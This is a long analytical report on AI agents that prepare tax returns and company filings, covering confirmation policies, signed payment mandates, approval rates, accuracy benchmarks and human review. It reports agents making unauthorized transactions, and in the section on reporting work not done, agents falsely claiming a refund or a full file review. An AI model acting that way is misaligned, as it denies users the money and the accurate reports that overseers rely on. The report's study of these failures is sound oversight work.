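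The Astra card, published in September 2026, measures bad outcomes instead. OpenAI gave agents ambiguous instructions in workplace applications, such as those for email, sales and project management, that contained easily confused items. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy, which lists when the agent must get the user's approval.

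| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any bad outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any bad outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths. It made less difference to Astra, which made them less often than Sol without the policy. With the policy, Astra still made unauthorized transactions at a rate of about one in 23.

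Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, but its unauthorized-transaction rate in a later test was 7.4%, most likely because OpenAI designed that test to be adversarial. An agent may also properly ask for approval of one purchase and then make a different one, which a test that only checks whether the agent asks could miss.

OpenAI's tables give no task counts for either test, so readers can conclude little from the smaller differences. Astra's drop from 6.8% to 4.3% could easily be chance if each setup had 100 tasks, but not if each had 5,000. Anthropic published counts for its blocking model, which wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 harmful ones. None of these tests involved tax returns or company filings. The results support using a confirmation policy, but a failure rate of one in 23 on hard cases is too high for the policy to be the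 only safeguard before a draft reaches the public register.

### Approving one filing, a batch or a rule

Suppose a filing service has prepared 200 annual reports for clients who have authorized it to sign. An employee who approves them one at a time, spending two minutes on each, needs six hours and 40 minutes. In principle she gives every report some attention, but the 150th probably gets less than the first.

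With batch approval, she sees all 200 reports in a list. If 180 match last year's reports and 20 contain changes, she can open the 20, look at a sample of the rest and approve everything together. The list also makes some errors easier to see, such as the agent entering the same email address for 60 unrelated companies. Nobody reading a single report would notice that, but the repetition is obvious in a column. The drawback is that one careless click submits all 200 reports.

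The batch should therefore consist of finished documents, and any report the agent adds or changes afterward should need a new approval. Batch approval also can't replace other people's signatures, such as those of an accountant's clients on their declarations.

There is some evidence that people pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. The comparison is suggestive at best, because people may reject a plan over taste rather than because they found an error.

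Under standing permission, the person approves a rule before the documents exist. For the baker's annual report, the rule might limit the amount (a state fee of up to $60), the purpose (a report with every field unchanged from last year), and the time (filing between March 1 and April 30). If a manager leaves and somebody records it, the report falls outside the rule and the baker has to review it. The rule wouldn't catch an old address that nobody has updated, so the permission should expire, and the baker should have to confirm the facts before renewing it.

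### Signed payment mandates

Payments have the most fully specified form of standing permission. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. At launch, these were the intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the user is buying and a payment mandate for how she pays. Work on the standard continues at FIDO, an industry body best known for sign-in standards, according to AP2.

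Suppose the baker asks an agent to buy kitchen scales and stays to approve the purchase. Slightly condensed, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* are:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method and passes the proposed purchase to a "trusted surface." This is a confirmation screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
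3. The screen shows the baker the purchase, checks her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the two mandates. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the shop's record, ties both mandates to that cart.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details. That company verifies it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current cart before it starts the charge. The payment processor runs its own check, and both return signed receipts.

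If the shop's record of the cart changes after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the sale can't go through. This prevents an agent from sending something other than what the user approved.

If the baker would rather not wait, she approves limits instead of a cart: one set of scales, from either of two shops, for at most $200, by Friday. The trusted surface signs these as "open" mandates, which contain the agent's cryptographic key so that a thief can't use them with another agent. When the agent finds scales, it signs "closed" mandates for the purchase and sends them with the open ones. The shop's code checks the cart against her limits, and the card company's code checks the payment. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a limit that the code doesn't recognize counts as failed. The shop can then ask the baker to approve the cart herself.

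The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a price range, a list of payees, a number of repeat purchases, a range of dates and a total budget. These limits need to be considered together. A $200 cap on a purchase that may recur monthly for a year allows $2,400 of spending unless there is also a budget, and a budget works only if somebody adds up the earlier purchases. Separate limits for each payee also add up. If each of three suppliers has a $500 limit, adding a fourth with the same limit raises the possible total from $1,500 to $2,000. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee. Confusion over units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the price range in whole cents, but the sample beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a shop read the baker's limit of 20,000 cents as $20,000, it would allow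 100 times the intended amount.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show which cart or limits the trusted surface signed for, and that the purchase matched them. They also show what the screen should have displayed, but the baker may have pressed her finger to the sensor without looking at the screen, so AP2 slightly overstates the case when it describes them as evidence of what the user "saw."

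The strength of this evidence also depends on who signed. In one of AP2's two arrangements, the company that provides the agent also runs the confirmation screen and signs the mandate with its own key. The mandate is then in effect the company's statement that the baker consented, which is weak evidence if her dispute is with that company.

A mandate also doesn't prove that the agent chose well. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in a file hijack an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits cap the baker's loss at $200, but the agent may still buy her bad scales for less than that.

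A mandate for a filing could prove that the baker authorized a particular annual report, or any report within certain limits. The state's filing office, or a service that handles the report before the office receives it, would have to run the checks that the shop runs. But the office usually can't confirm from a signed document that the address in it is true, the way a shop can compare a price with a limit.

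### How often people approve

The best data on approvals come from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that users accept 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of request, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean users became less careful.

An Anthropic study published in February 2026 compared newer and more experienced users. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users tended to step in when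 something seemed unusual.

People seem, then, to move from approving each step to watching and intervening. Part of the change may have little to do with trust. Anthropic points out in the study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have been adjusting it to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who left.

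Watching an agent and intervening works poorly for filings. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through a long task and undo much of its work, but a submission takes one command and can't be interrupted afterward. Unlike these programmers, the baker has little chance to get into the habit of approving without checking, because she approves one annual report a year. An accountant who approves dozens of returns a day in March faces much the same risk as the programmers.

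A 97% approval rate doesn't reveal whether anyone is reading. Suppose an agent prepares 100 filings, three of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches all three. She approves 97, and all of those are right. Now suppose 20 are wrong and she catches only three. She again approves 97, but 17 of them are wrong. In general, if she never rejects a correct filing,

approval rate = 1 − (share of filings that are wrong × detection rate),

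where the detection rate is the share of wrong filings that she identifies as wrong. A good agent with a careful reviewer and a bad agent with a careless one can produce the same number.

Rechecking the approved filings would distinguish the two cases. If an independent expert rechecked all 97 and found 17 errors, there were originally 20 errors and the reviewer caught three, or 15%. In practice, a firm would recheck a random sample of the approved filings, along with the rejected ones, since the reviewer may have rejected some that were correct. It could also plant known errors in drafts and remove them before submission. Anthropic did something similar with paid testers, who caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

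Signals that are easier to collect are less conclusive. A reviewer who approves a 300-word screen in four seconds can't have read it, but a longer time doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been answering the phone. It is more informative to check whether the reviewer opened the source documents or corrected anything. The approval rate becomes more useful if software handles the routine cases and sends the reviewer only the doubtful ones, because a careful reviewer's rate should then fall. If it stays at 97%, the reviewer is probably not reading.

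### An approval screen for an annual report

Suppose the baker has moved her shop and her brother has stopped managing the company with her. The agent has prepared the annual report for an imaginary state that charges $60 for it. Her approval screen could begin with this table:

| Field | On the state's record | In this report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main office | 14 Mill Lane | 220 Harbor Street | Your lease, signed March 3, page 1 |
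| Managers | You and your brother | You | Your message of March 9: "he's out of it now." No document confirms this. |
| Mailing address | 14 Mill Lane | 14 Mill Lane (no change) | Last year's report. This is your old office address. Do you still get mail there? |

Below the table, the screen would explain what filing does:

> Filing this report updates the state's public record. It does not transfer your brother's share of the company or end his rights under your company agreement. You cannot withdraw the report after the state accepts it. To correct a mistake, you would have to file an amendment for $25, and the original would stay on the public record. The state fee is $60, due May 1.

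She could then choose "File this report," "Change something" or "Don't file."

The approval screen shows the changed fields first, next to the old values, because the baker can judge a change faster than she can proofread a whole form. It also shows the mailing address, even though it is unchanged, because it matches an office she has left and is therefore the most likely mistake in the report. The remaining fields should be one click away, since her signature covers the whole report.

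The line about managers is based on a vague remark. Her brother may have stopped baking but remained a manager, and the agent shouldn't decide which is true. The "File this report" button should stay inactive until she answers the question "Has your brother stopped being a manager of the company?" She is less likely to answer that without thinking than to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this report" without thinking. The screen should ask as few such questions as possible so that she keeps thinking about each one. In a year when nothing has changed, it might only ask her to confirm the addresses and the manager.

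Ordinary code should build the table from the finished document, as AP2's trusted surface does for payments. If the agent wrote the table, it could repeat its own misunderstanding or describe a document slightly different from the one it is about to send. When the baker clicks "File this report," the software should submit exactly the version she saw. If the state's website then requires something new or charges $75 instead of $60, her approval no longer applies, and the agent has to show her a new screen for approval.

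## How often the finished work is wrong, and what software catches

An approval screen matters much more if an agent's drafts are often wrong. In two recent tests, even the best models got about one in three US individual tax returns wrong when they worked without tax software.

The more detailed test is *TaxLab*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) from DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University. DAPLab first wrote 3,142 rules covering 63 federal income tax issues. Each rule fills in one field of a form and lists the facts and other fields it depends on, along with its official source. A certified public accountant (CPA) checked every rule against its source. Running the rules on a taxpayer's facts produces a correct return and a record of which fields each fact affects. When an agent gets a field wrong, the lab can therefore identify the tax issue involved.

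The 55 taxpayers in the test are fictional. A CPA designed 10 starting cases, a language model generated facts to test more of the rules, and a CPA reviewed all 55 cases and their correct returns. Two cases typically share only about a fifth of their issues or rules, so an agent can't score well by mastering one kind of return.

Each agent gets some of the facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance, an empty workbook for the return and 30 minutes. A simulated taxpayer holds back the remaining facts and answers only the specific question the agent asks. If the agent never asks about child care costs, for example, it never learns of them. DAPLab tested nine models this way and scored them on three measures:

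| Measure | What has to be right | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return accuracy | The final outcome on Form 1040 | 81.8% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Field accuracy | Each field that a CPA selected, counted separately | 91.9% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Whole-filing accuracy | All of those fields in the same return | 64.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Whole-filing accuracy, the share of filings in which every checked field is right, is the measure closest to what a taxpayer declares when she signs. More than a third of Opus 5.5's returns had at least one wrong field. Because the test had only 55 cases, the model's true whole-filing accuracy on similar returns could plausibly be from about 50% to 75%.

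A return can also have the right outcome despite a wrong field. No model got more than 64.0% of filings entirely right, so at least 18% of Fable 5.1's returns must have had the right outcome despite containing a mistake. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a wrong figure may belong to a deduction the taxpayer doesn't use. Such a mistake may cost nothing this year, but some figures carry forward into the next return.

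The stronger models made most of their remaining mistakes on a few issues. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. Weaker models made mistakes on a wider range of issues. Access to the IRS guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's whole-filing accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, or about four returns in 55.

Commercial agents may do better than these scores indicate, because they can leave the arithmetic to tax software. They may also do worse, because the simulated taxpayer presumably knows the facts and reports them accurately, and real clients often don't.

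A newer test reached almost the same result with different cases. In *Law And Order* (October 2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues reported that GPT-6 with web search got 66% of returns and 88.6% of individual cells right. The cases come from *TaxCalcBench* (2025) by Bock, Molisee and colleagues, in which the best model of the time got 32% of returns right. Each case supplies all the facts at the start, so GPT-6 got about a third of the returns wrong even though it didn't have to ask anyone for information.

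### Why a 98% accurate form is often wrong

A seller that advertises 98% accuracy may be counting correct fields instead of correct filings. Suppose a form has 20 fields, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors in different fields are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%, so about a third of the forms would contain an error. With 50 fields, nearly two-thirds would.

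Errors in real filings tend to cluster, which changes how many filings are wrong. A batch of 100 of these 20-field forms has 2,000 fields. If 40 fields are wrong and each is on a different form, 40 forms are wrong. If the errors come in groups of ten, only four forms are wrong. With 98% of fields correct, anywhere from 60% to 98% of forms could be entirely correct, so a buyer can't calculate whole-filing accuracy from field accuracy.

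Tax errors cluster because some fields are calculated from others. If an agent enters the baker as single when she is married, her standard deduction, tax and refund can all be wrong too. In the 26 forms that Han and colleagues examined, some cells depended on a chain of 30 earlier steps. Accuracy fell along such chains in *Realm*, a tax benchmark from the AI company micro1. Three models from early 2026 passed about 50% of the checks on values they only had to copy, 40% of those on intermediate calculations and 23% of those on final figures such as the refund. Newer models score higher than all three, but their calculations still depend on earlier fields.

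In October, GPT-6 got 88.6% of cells right. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed only about 9% of 20-cell returns correctly. It completed 66%, so its errors must also have been concentrated in a minority of returns.

Whole-filing accuracy doesn't distinguish a $3 error from a $3,000 one. When Han and colleagues allowed each figure to be off by up to $5, GPT-6's score rose from 66% to 78%. About a third of its wrong returns were therefore wrong by amounts few taxpayers would care about. A useful accuracy claim would include both the share of filings with any error and the size of the errors.

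The same gap appears outside tax returns. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 research questions, mostly on federal corporate tax, with an average of about 24 required checks each. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.64% when answers could earn partial credit, but only 49.22% of its answers passed every check. Because the benchmark tests written research answers rather than submitted returns, a failed check may mean that the answer left out a statute, which matters less than a wrong figure on a filing. An AI model does all the grading.

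### Company filings, customs codes and medical forms

The baker's annual report is much shorter than a tax return, so an agent probably makes fewer mistakes on it. But nobody seems to have published an accuracy test for such reports, or for applications for public benefits. The available studies cover documents that are harder to complete or only loosely similar.

*FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Most of the filings came from companies preparing to sell shares to the public. One agent played the SEC's reviewer and looked for gaps in a filing, and a second played the company's lawyer and revised it. A separate AI grader then compared the result with the requests that the SEC's staff had actually made. Each of the eight setups finished at least 99% of the 380 tasks, but none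 satisfied all the staff's requests in more than 5.26% of them.

The test behind that figure was harsher than it looks, because the agents had to work out what the SEC's staff would object to, and two human reviewers might not raise the same objections either. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would get an address wrong on an annual report. It does show that agents can have a high completion rate and very few complete successes, so a seller's count of finished filings doesn't show how many are correct.

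One difficult field can decide whether a customs entry is right. An importer must give each product a tariff code, which determines the duty. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested models on US codes taken from official rulings. Its specially trained model got all ten digits right 40% of the time, and GPT-5-Thinking managed about 25%. Current models may do better, although *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) argues that simply asking a model for the code fails, and proposes a fixed six-stage process instead. An agent could have excellent field accuracy because it copied the importer's name, address and invoice total perfectly, and still get the tariff code wrong, which is the only field that takes judgment.

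The most encouraging figures come from health care. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an AI system that fills in forms during phone calls with patients. The developers had people recheck every form field in a random 2.5% of calls. In the first of two periods in late 2025, reviewers corrected 0.117% of fields and found at least one error in 0.58% of calls. In the second, they corrected more of the fields (0.17%) but found errors in fewer of the calls (0.44%), so either the errors were more clustered or the forms were shorter. The rates may be so much lower than for tax because these forms mostly record what somebody has just said, without a long chain of calculations. An annual report is more like these forms than like a tax return, except that last year's answers may be out of date.

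### When the agent reports work it did not do

An agent may get a filing's contents wrong, or it may report that it has filed a document when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls the second failure "false success" and gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer her $686 refund has gone to her card when the database shows no refund.

Advani compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service cases. On both airline and retail tasks, agents failed about 22% of the time and claimed success in just under half of those failures, so a customer would have received a false report in roughly one case in ten. On telecom tasks, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check the result independently on those tasks, which may explain the lower rate,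 but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

More recent models also misreport how thoroughly they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files short enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

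The baker's filing service can easily guard against the first kind of false report by ignoring the agent's message and either waiting for the state's confirmation number or looking up the company on the public register. The second kind is harder to detect because no register records whether an agent read page 3 of her lease. The service would have to log the documents the agent opened and compare them with the ones she supplied.

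### How often human preparers are wrong

An error in every third return may not be disqualifying, because people also make errors in many returns. The best official data come from random IRS audits of returns for tax years 2006 to 2009. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a summary by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that an estimated 60% of returns by paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of those that taxpayers prepared themselves. A return counted as having an error if the audit changed the tax due or the refund.

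These figures don't prove that hiring a preparer makes a return worse, because people with complicated finances are more likely to hire one. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (McTigue, 2014), presented to the Senate, reports that in 2011 data, 63% of taxpayers who itemized their deductions used a preparer, compared with 53% of those who took the standard deduction. Some errors must also have started with clients who didn't tell their preparers about all their income.

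Undercover visits avoid both problems, because the investigators choose the facts and know the right answer. McTigue's team visited 19 randomly selected offices of preparer chains in 2014, posing as a waitress or a mechanic. Only two offices calculated the right refund. Eight came within $100 of it, but seven calculated refunds that were more than $2,600 too high. Twelve left out income that wasn't on a wage statement, such as cash tips.

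The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, ran a similar test in the 2025 filing season, with 53 visits to preparers without professional credentials. According to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*, every return in one of its three scenarios claimed the wrong refund, and every return in another misreported the income of a home business. The preparers routinely failed to ask relevant questions. The center chose issues that people often get wrong, so ordinary returns from the same offices would probably have fewer errors.

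Volunteers in the IRS's program for people with low or moderate incomes score much better. In IRS's *Quality Statistical Sample Review Results for SPEC Partners and Employees* (2025), reviewers found 127 of 133 returns accurate. The accuracy rate weighted to represent all eligible sites was 95.77%, with a 90% confidence interval from 89.83% to 98.74%. The IRS had planned to review 330 returns but cut back on travel, and it excluded new sites and very small ones. Its reviewers worked from the interview and the client's documents, so they could easily miss income that the client never mentioned. Random audits are more thorough, which is one reason the volunteers' 4% error rate isn't directly comparable with the paid preparers' 60%.

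None of these studies gave people and agents the same returns, so they can't show which are more accurate. Fable 5.1 reached the right outcome on 81.8% of TaxLab's cases and McTigue's preparers did so in two of 19, but those preparers were a small sample from one city. A careful CPA may well be more accurate than either. The evidence does show that human preparation can't be assumed to be nearly error-free. It also suggests that people and agents share a weakness in noticing that a fact is missing and asking for it.

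### What ordinary software removes

The simplest checks cover only format. They can reject a tax number with eight digits instead of nine, an empty required field or ownership shares that total 110%. Tax agencies run such checks when a return arrives. The IRS rejected returns from 35,675 users of Direct File, its former free filing program, for containing something "not expected or allowed," according to Accounting Today's *IRS underreported costs of Direct File*. Direct File didn't warn taxpayers of these errors before they submitted, according to Accounting Today's *IRS overestimated Direct File costs before ending program*. A filing agent can run the same checks before it submits the return, while the baker is still there to answer questions.

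Direct File also began importing some wage and income records. If software transfers a figure from the original electronic record, neither a person nor a model can mistype it. The figure can still be wrong if the employer reported it incorrectly.

A calculation engine removes most of the errors that occur after the taxpayer's information is entered. It is conventional software that computes every line of the return from that information by fixed rules. Bock and colleagues describe a model that had to find the tax for a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income. It took 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the rest, which gives $2,789. But the IRS requires taxpayers with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. A format check would accept either number, but an engine would always use the table.

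Building an engine is laborious because people have to translate thousands of written instructions into code. Bock and colleagues, whose employer sells one, estimate that only about a dozen have ever existed. AI can now do much of that translation. Han and colleagues had models use the official instructions to write a small function for each cell of a form. They ran the functions on sample returns that people had prepared, had the model rewrite any that gave a wrong answer, and then tested the finished program on returns it had never processed. The program GPT-6 wrote got every return for tax year 2025 right, while the model got 66% right when it worked out each return itself. The published percentages suggest that 40 returns were tested with the program and 50 without it, so the two groups may not be identical, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

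This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a tax agent. The model should collect the facts and choose the forms, and tested code should do the rest.

Coded rules have a different weakness, because one faulty rule causes an error in every filing it applies to. GPT-5.5's program for tax year 2024 got 91.4% of cells right but only 18 of 51 returns, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line, which made the return wrong for every taxpayer who was due a refund. A person who misreads an instruction might get a few dozen returns wrong in a season, but a program used by a million people could get a large share of their returns wrong.

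Passing a test doesn't rule out such mistakes. The returns in Han and colleagues' final test exercised only about 73% of the rules' branches, the alternative paths for different kinds of taxpayer. A rule for widowed taxpayers can stay wrong for years if no test case includes a widowed taxpayer. For example, the team found that the human-written code they were using as the standard gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

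Commercial and volunteer-built tax programs have had such errors too. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites one program that misapplied the eligibility rules for the earned income credit and another that blocked eligible people from claiming health insurance credits. Developers struggle to find these errors because nobody has an official answer for every possible taxpayer. One solution is to compare a program's results for pairs of invented taxpayers, which doesn't require knowing the correct amounts. For example, someone with a higher income should never owe less tax than an otherwise identical person with a lower one.

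A test that only checks whether people with higher incomes owe more tax can miss an error that affects everyone. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use the example of a single person with $20,000 of taxable income, who owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything gives $2,400, but it passes because the tax still rises with income. Their improved test measures how fast the tax rises. An extra dollar of income should add 10 cents of tax below $11,600 and 12 cents above it, but the faulty program adds 12 cents in both places.

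### A second AI as reviewer

Some sellers add an AI reviewer to catch errors that fixed rules can't. TaxGPT, for example, uses a second AI system, Andrew, to check its returns against the source documents. An AI reviewer can detect that a return omits interest shown on a bank statement, which a calculation engine without the statement could not. But TaxGPT's launch claims, as reported in *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* (Bramwell, 2026), don't include a detection rate for Andrew.

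In FilingLoop, the AI reviewer raised only about a third of the concerns in the SEC's letters, even after learning from earlier cases. Its misses accounted for 87.6% of the requests still unmet at the end, because the agent revising the filing couldn't fix problems that the reviewer hadn't raised. Finding an omission in a long company filing is harder than matching a return against a wage statement, so Andrew may do considerably better.

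Reviewing the agent's own account of its work is riskier than reviewing the documents. Advani gave AI judges the records of agents' work and asked whether each agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service cases. The judges tended to rate agents as successful when their closing messages were confident. A simple program trained to spot word patterns that accompany false success scored 0.83. The judges were older models, and current ones may make this mistake less often, but a reviewer that can check the database for a refund doesn't need to rely on how the agent describes it.

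A second AI is also more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 returns wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of wrong returns whatever the cause. Six wrong returns remain. Now suppose 15 of the 30 errors come from a misreading of the law that the reviewer shares. It catches none of those and 80% of the other 15, so 18 wrong returns remain, three times as many. A seller that tested the reviewer only on the kinds of error it can detect would still advertise an 80% detection rate.

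Two copies of the same model are the most likely to share a misreading, but switching to another supplier's model may not prevent it. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and an ambiguous instruction can mislead all of the models. Vals AI published the results of 18 models on one question about New York and California tax credits. Twelve scored zero, and 11 of those failed the same required check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from several businesses. The 11 included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. This is only one question, and it didn't directly raise that point, so the models may have left it out rather than got it wrong. Even so, a second model that leaves out the same point wouldn't help the client catch the omission.

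A reviewer is more independent if it works from different evidence. It can read the original documents without seeing the first agent's explanation, recalculate the return with an engine, or compare the company's address with the state's register. Smyth and colleagues' results suggest also checking which documents the reviewer opened before accepting its report that everything matches.

### A false fact that passes every check

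To claim the earned income credit for a child, a taxpayer generally must have lived with the child for more than half the year. Suppose the baker's niece lived with her for five months last year, but the baker, counting from memory, tells the agent it was seven.

Seven is a possible number of months, so the format check accepts it. The coded rule allows the credit because seven is more than half of 12, and the engine calculates the amount correctly. The AI reviewer compares the return with the baker's conversation and finds "seven" in both. All four checks have approved the return, but none has tested whether the niece was there in July. Better coding of the tax rules wouldn't help, because the rule gives the right answer for the number it received.

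Some false information conflicts with a document the agent has or could request. If the niece's school records show another address from June, a reviewer with access to them could ask about it. A reviewer could also question an old business address that conflicts with a new lease. Other facts are not documented anywhere, such as the cash tips that 12 of McTigue's 19 preparers left out. For those, the agent has to ask a question that prompts the right memory. "Which months did your niece sleep at your home?" would probably work better than "Did she live with you for more than half the year?", because the baker would have to go through the calendar to answer it.

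### What official acceptance means

When the IRS accepts an electronic return, it confirms only that the return has arrived and passed the intake checks, not that the tax is right. Bock and colleagues point out that the IRS has no calculation engine of its own and doesn't know the correct tax in advance. The audits that found errors in half or more of returns examined returns that people had already filed.

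The IRS continues to screen returns after they arrive. By February 26, 2026, it had confirmed that identity thieves filed about 19,000 returns and had stopped $138.5 million in refunds, according to TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax. A return can therefore arrive properly completed even when the person named on it knows nothing about it.

The IRS can also reject a correct return. If the niece's mother claims her too, the IRS's system may reject whichever return arrives second, even if that return is the mother's and she is entitled to the claim.

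A state's filing office generally checks less than a tax agency does. It can check that a company's name is available, the required fields are filled in and the fee is paid, but it normally has no reason to send anyone to the listed address to confirm that the business is still there. The SEC's staff do read the filings of companies going public, often over several rounds of letters. Even so, Zhang and colleagues did not treat the SEC's final clearance as evidence that a filing had no remaining deficiencies, and they excluded 93 such records from their test.

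Acceptance is still worth recording, because it is good evidence that the agent did file. But a seller that advertises a 99% acceptance rate has shown only that its filings arrive in the right format. Customers whose filings are accepted with errors may not learn that anything needs attention, as they would after a rejection.

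## What human reviewers catch and miss

Once a wrong filing has passed every software check, as the baker's would with seven months instead of five, only a person can stop the agent from sending it. In recent experiments, though, reviewers of AI work caught only between a fifth and a little over half of the errors, and they were often confident in their judgment when they missed one.

### How to review a return or an annual report

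The IRS tells practitioners to review AI-created documents thoroughly but doesn't list the steps. A competent reviewer would do at least these five things:

1. Confirm the facts with the user. The reviewer asks the baker who owns the company, where it operates and who lived with her, preferably before showing her what the agent entered. Only she can answer, so she can't delegate this step.

2. Trace each figure to a source document, and check that it is the right document. Auditors who examined agents' work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that agents sometimes read only the most obvious source and concluded that a detail didn't exist. In one case the agent had read a schedule of shipping cutoffs, but the detail was in the full shipping log. Agents also added numbers without following their effect on the totals, so the reviewer should recheck the totals after any correction. An ordinary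 user can do most of this if she has the documents and some patience.

3. Test the legal choices. Someone has to decide whether the baker may deduct her new oven all at once, and whether the man who delivers her bread is an employee or a contractor. This usually needs a professional, because each option can look equally sensible to a layperson.

4. Look for omissions. The reviewer starts from the other end, with the pile of documents, the bank statements and last year's return, and ticks off each item as it turns up in the new one. Someone who starts from the return can examine only what is already in it. The baker knows about her cash tips and her second bank account, while a professional knows to ask about them.

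5. Confirm what the agent will send. This means checking the year, the company, the attachments and the account number for the refund, in the final version. The user can do this herself.

For most annual reports, the third step hardly applies, and an owner can do the whole review in a few minutes. But on a tax return, the baker can do perhaps three and a half of the five steps, and the ones she can't do are the ones where agents and preparers make expensive mistakes.

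Checking a sample of the figures catches far fewer errors than checking all of them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked short briefs against company statements. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective briefs when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. A person would probably miss a few even with nine, but the test gives an idea of how much spot-checking misses.

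### When the user can't judge the work

Many people use a filing agent because they don't know how to prepare the filing, which also leaves them poorly placed to review it. The best evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect.

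The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident, which is more worrying. Experience with AI agents didn't help either. Similarly, a baker who has used agents for years may be no better at spotting a wrong depreciation method than one who started last week.

Users can correct some of an agent's assumptions without any expertise, because they know things the agent doesn't. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to have a web agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The price depends on whether the family lives in Washington State. The agent assumed that the family didn't, apparently because claiming residency meant ticking a box. At a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the same agent assumed that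 the family did live there.

But only two of the 12 noticed it, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. So the user's knowledge helps only if the software points out the assumption. She also may not know which facts matter. The baker knows she was paid cash for a wedding cake, but she may not realize that this belongs on the return.

I think these results support a division in which the user reviews the facts, and tested code or a professional reviews the law. A professional doesn't need to redo the whole return. The baker could pay an accountant to answer three questions about the oven, the delivery man and her niece, as long as somebody has recognized that those are the right questions.

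### Measuring the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong filings that a reviewer identifies as wrong. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct filings that the reviewer flags as wrong, because a reviewer who rejected every filing would have a perfect detection rate. The detection rate also counts a filing with three mistakes as caught even if the reviewer found only one of them.

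No published experiment seems to have measured how often people catch errors in tax returns or annual reports that AI agents prepared. The nearest studies come from medicine, programming and web research.

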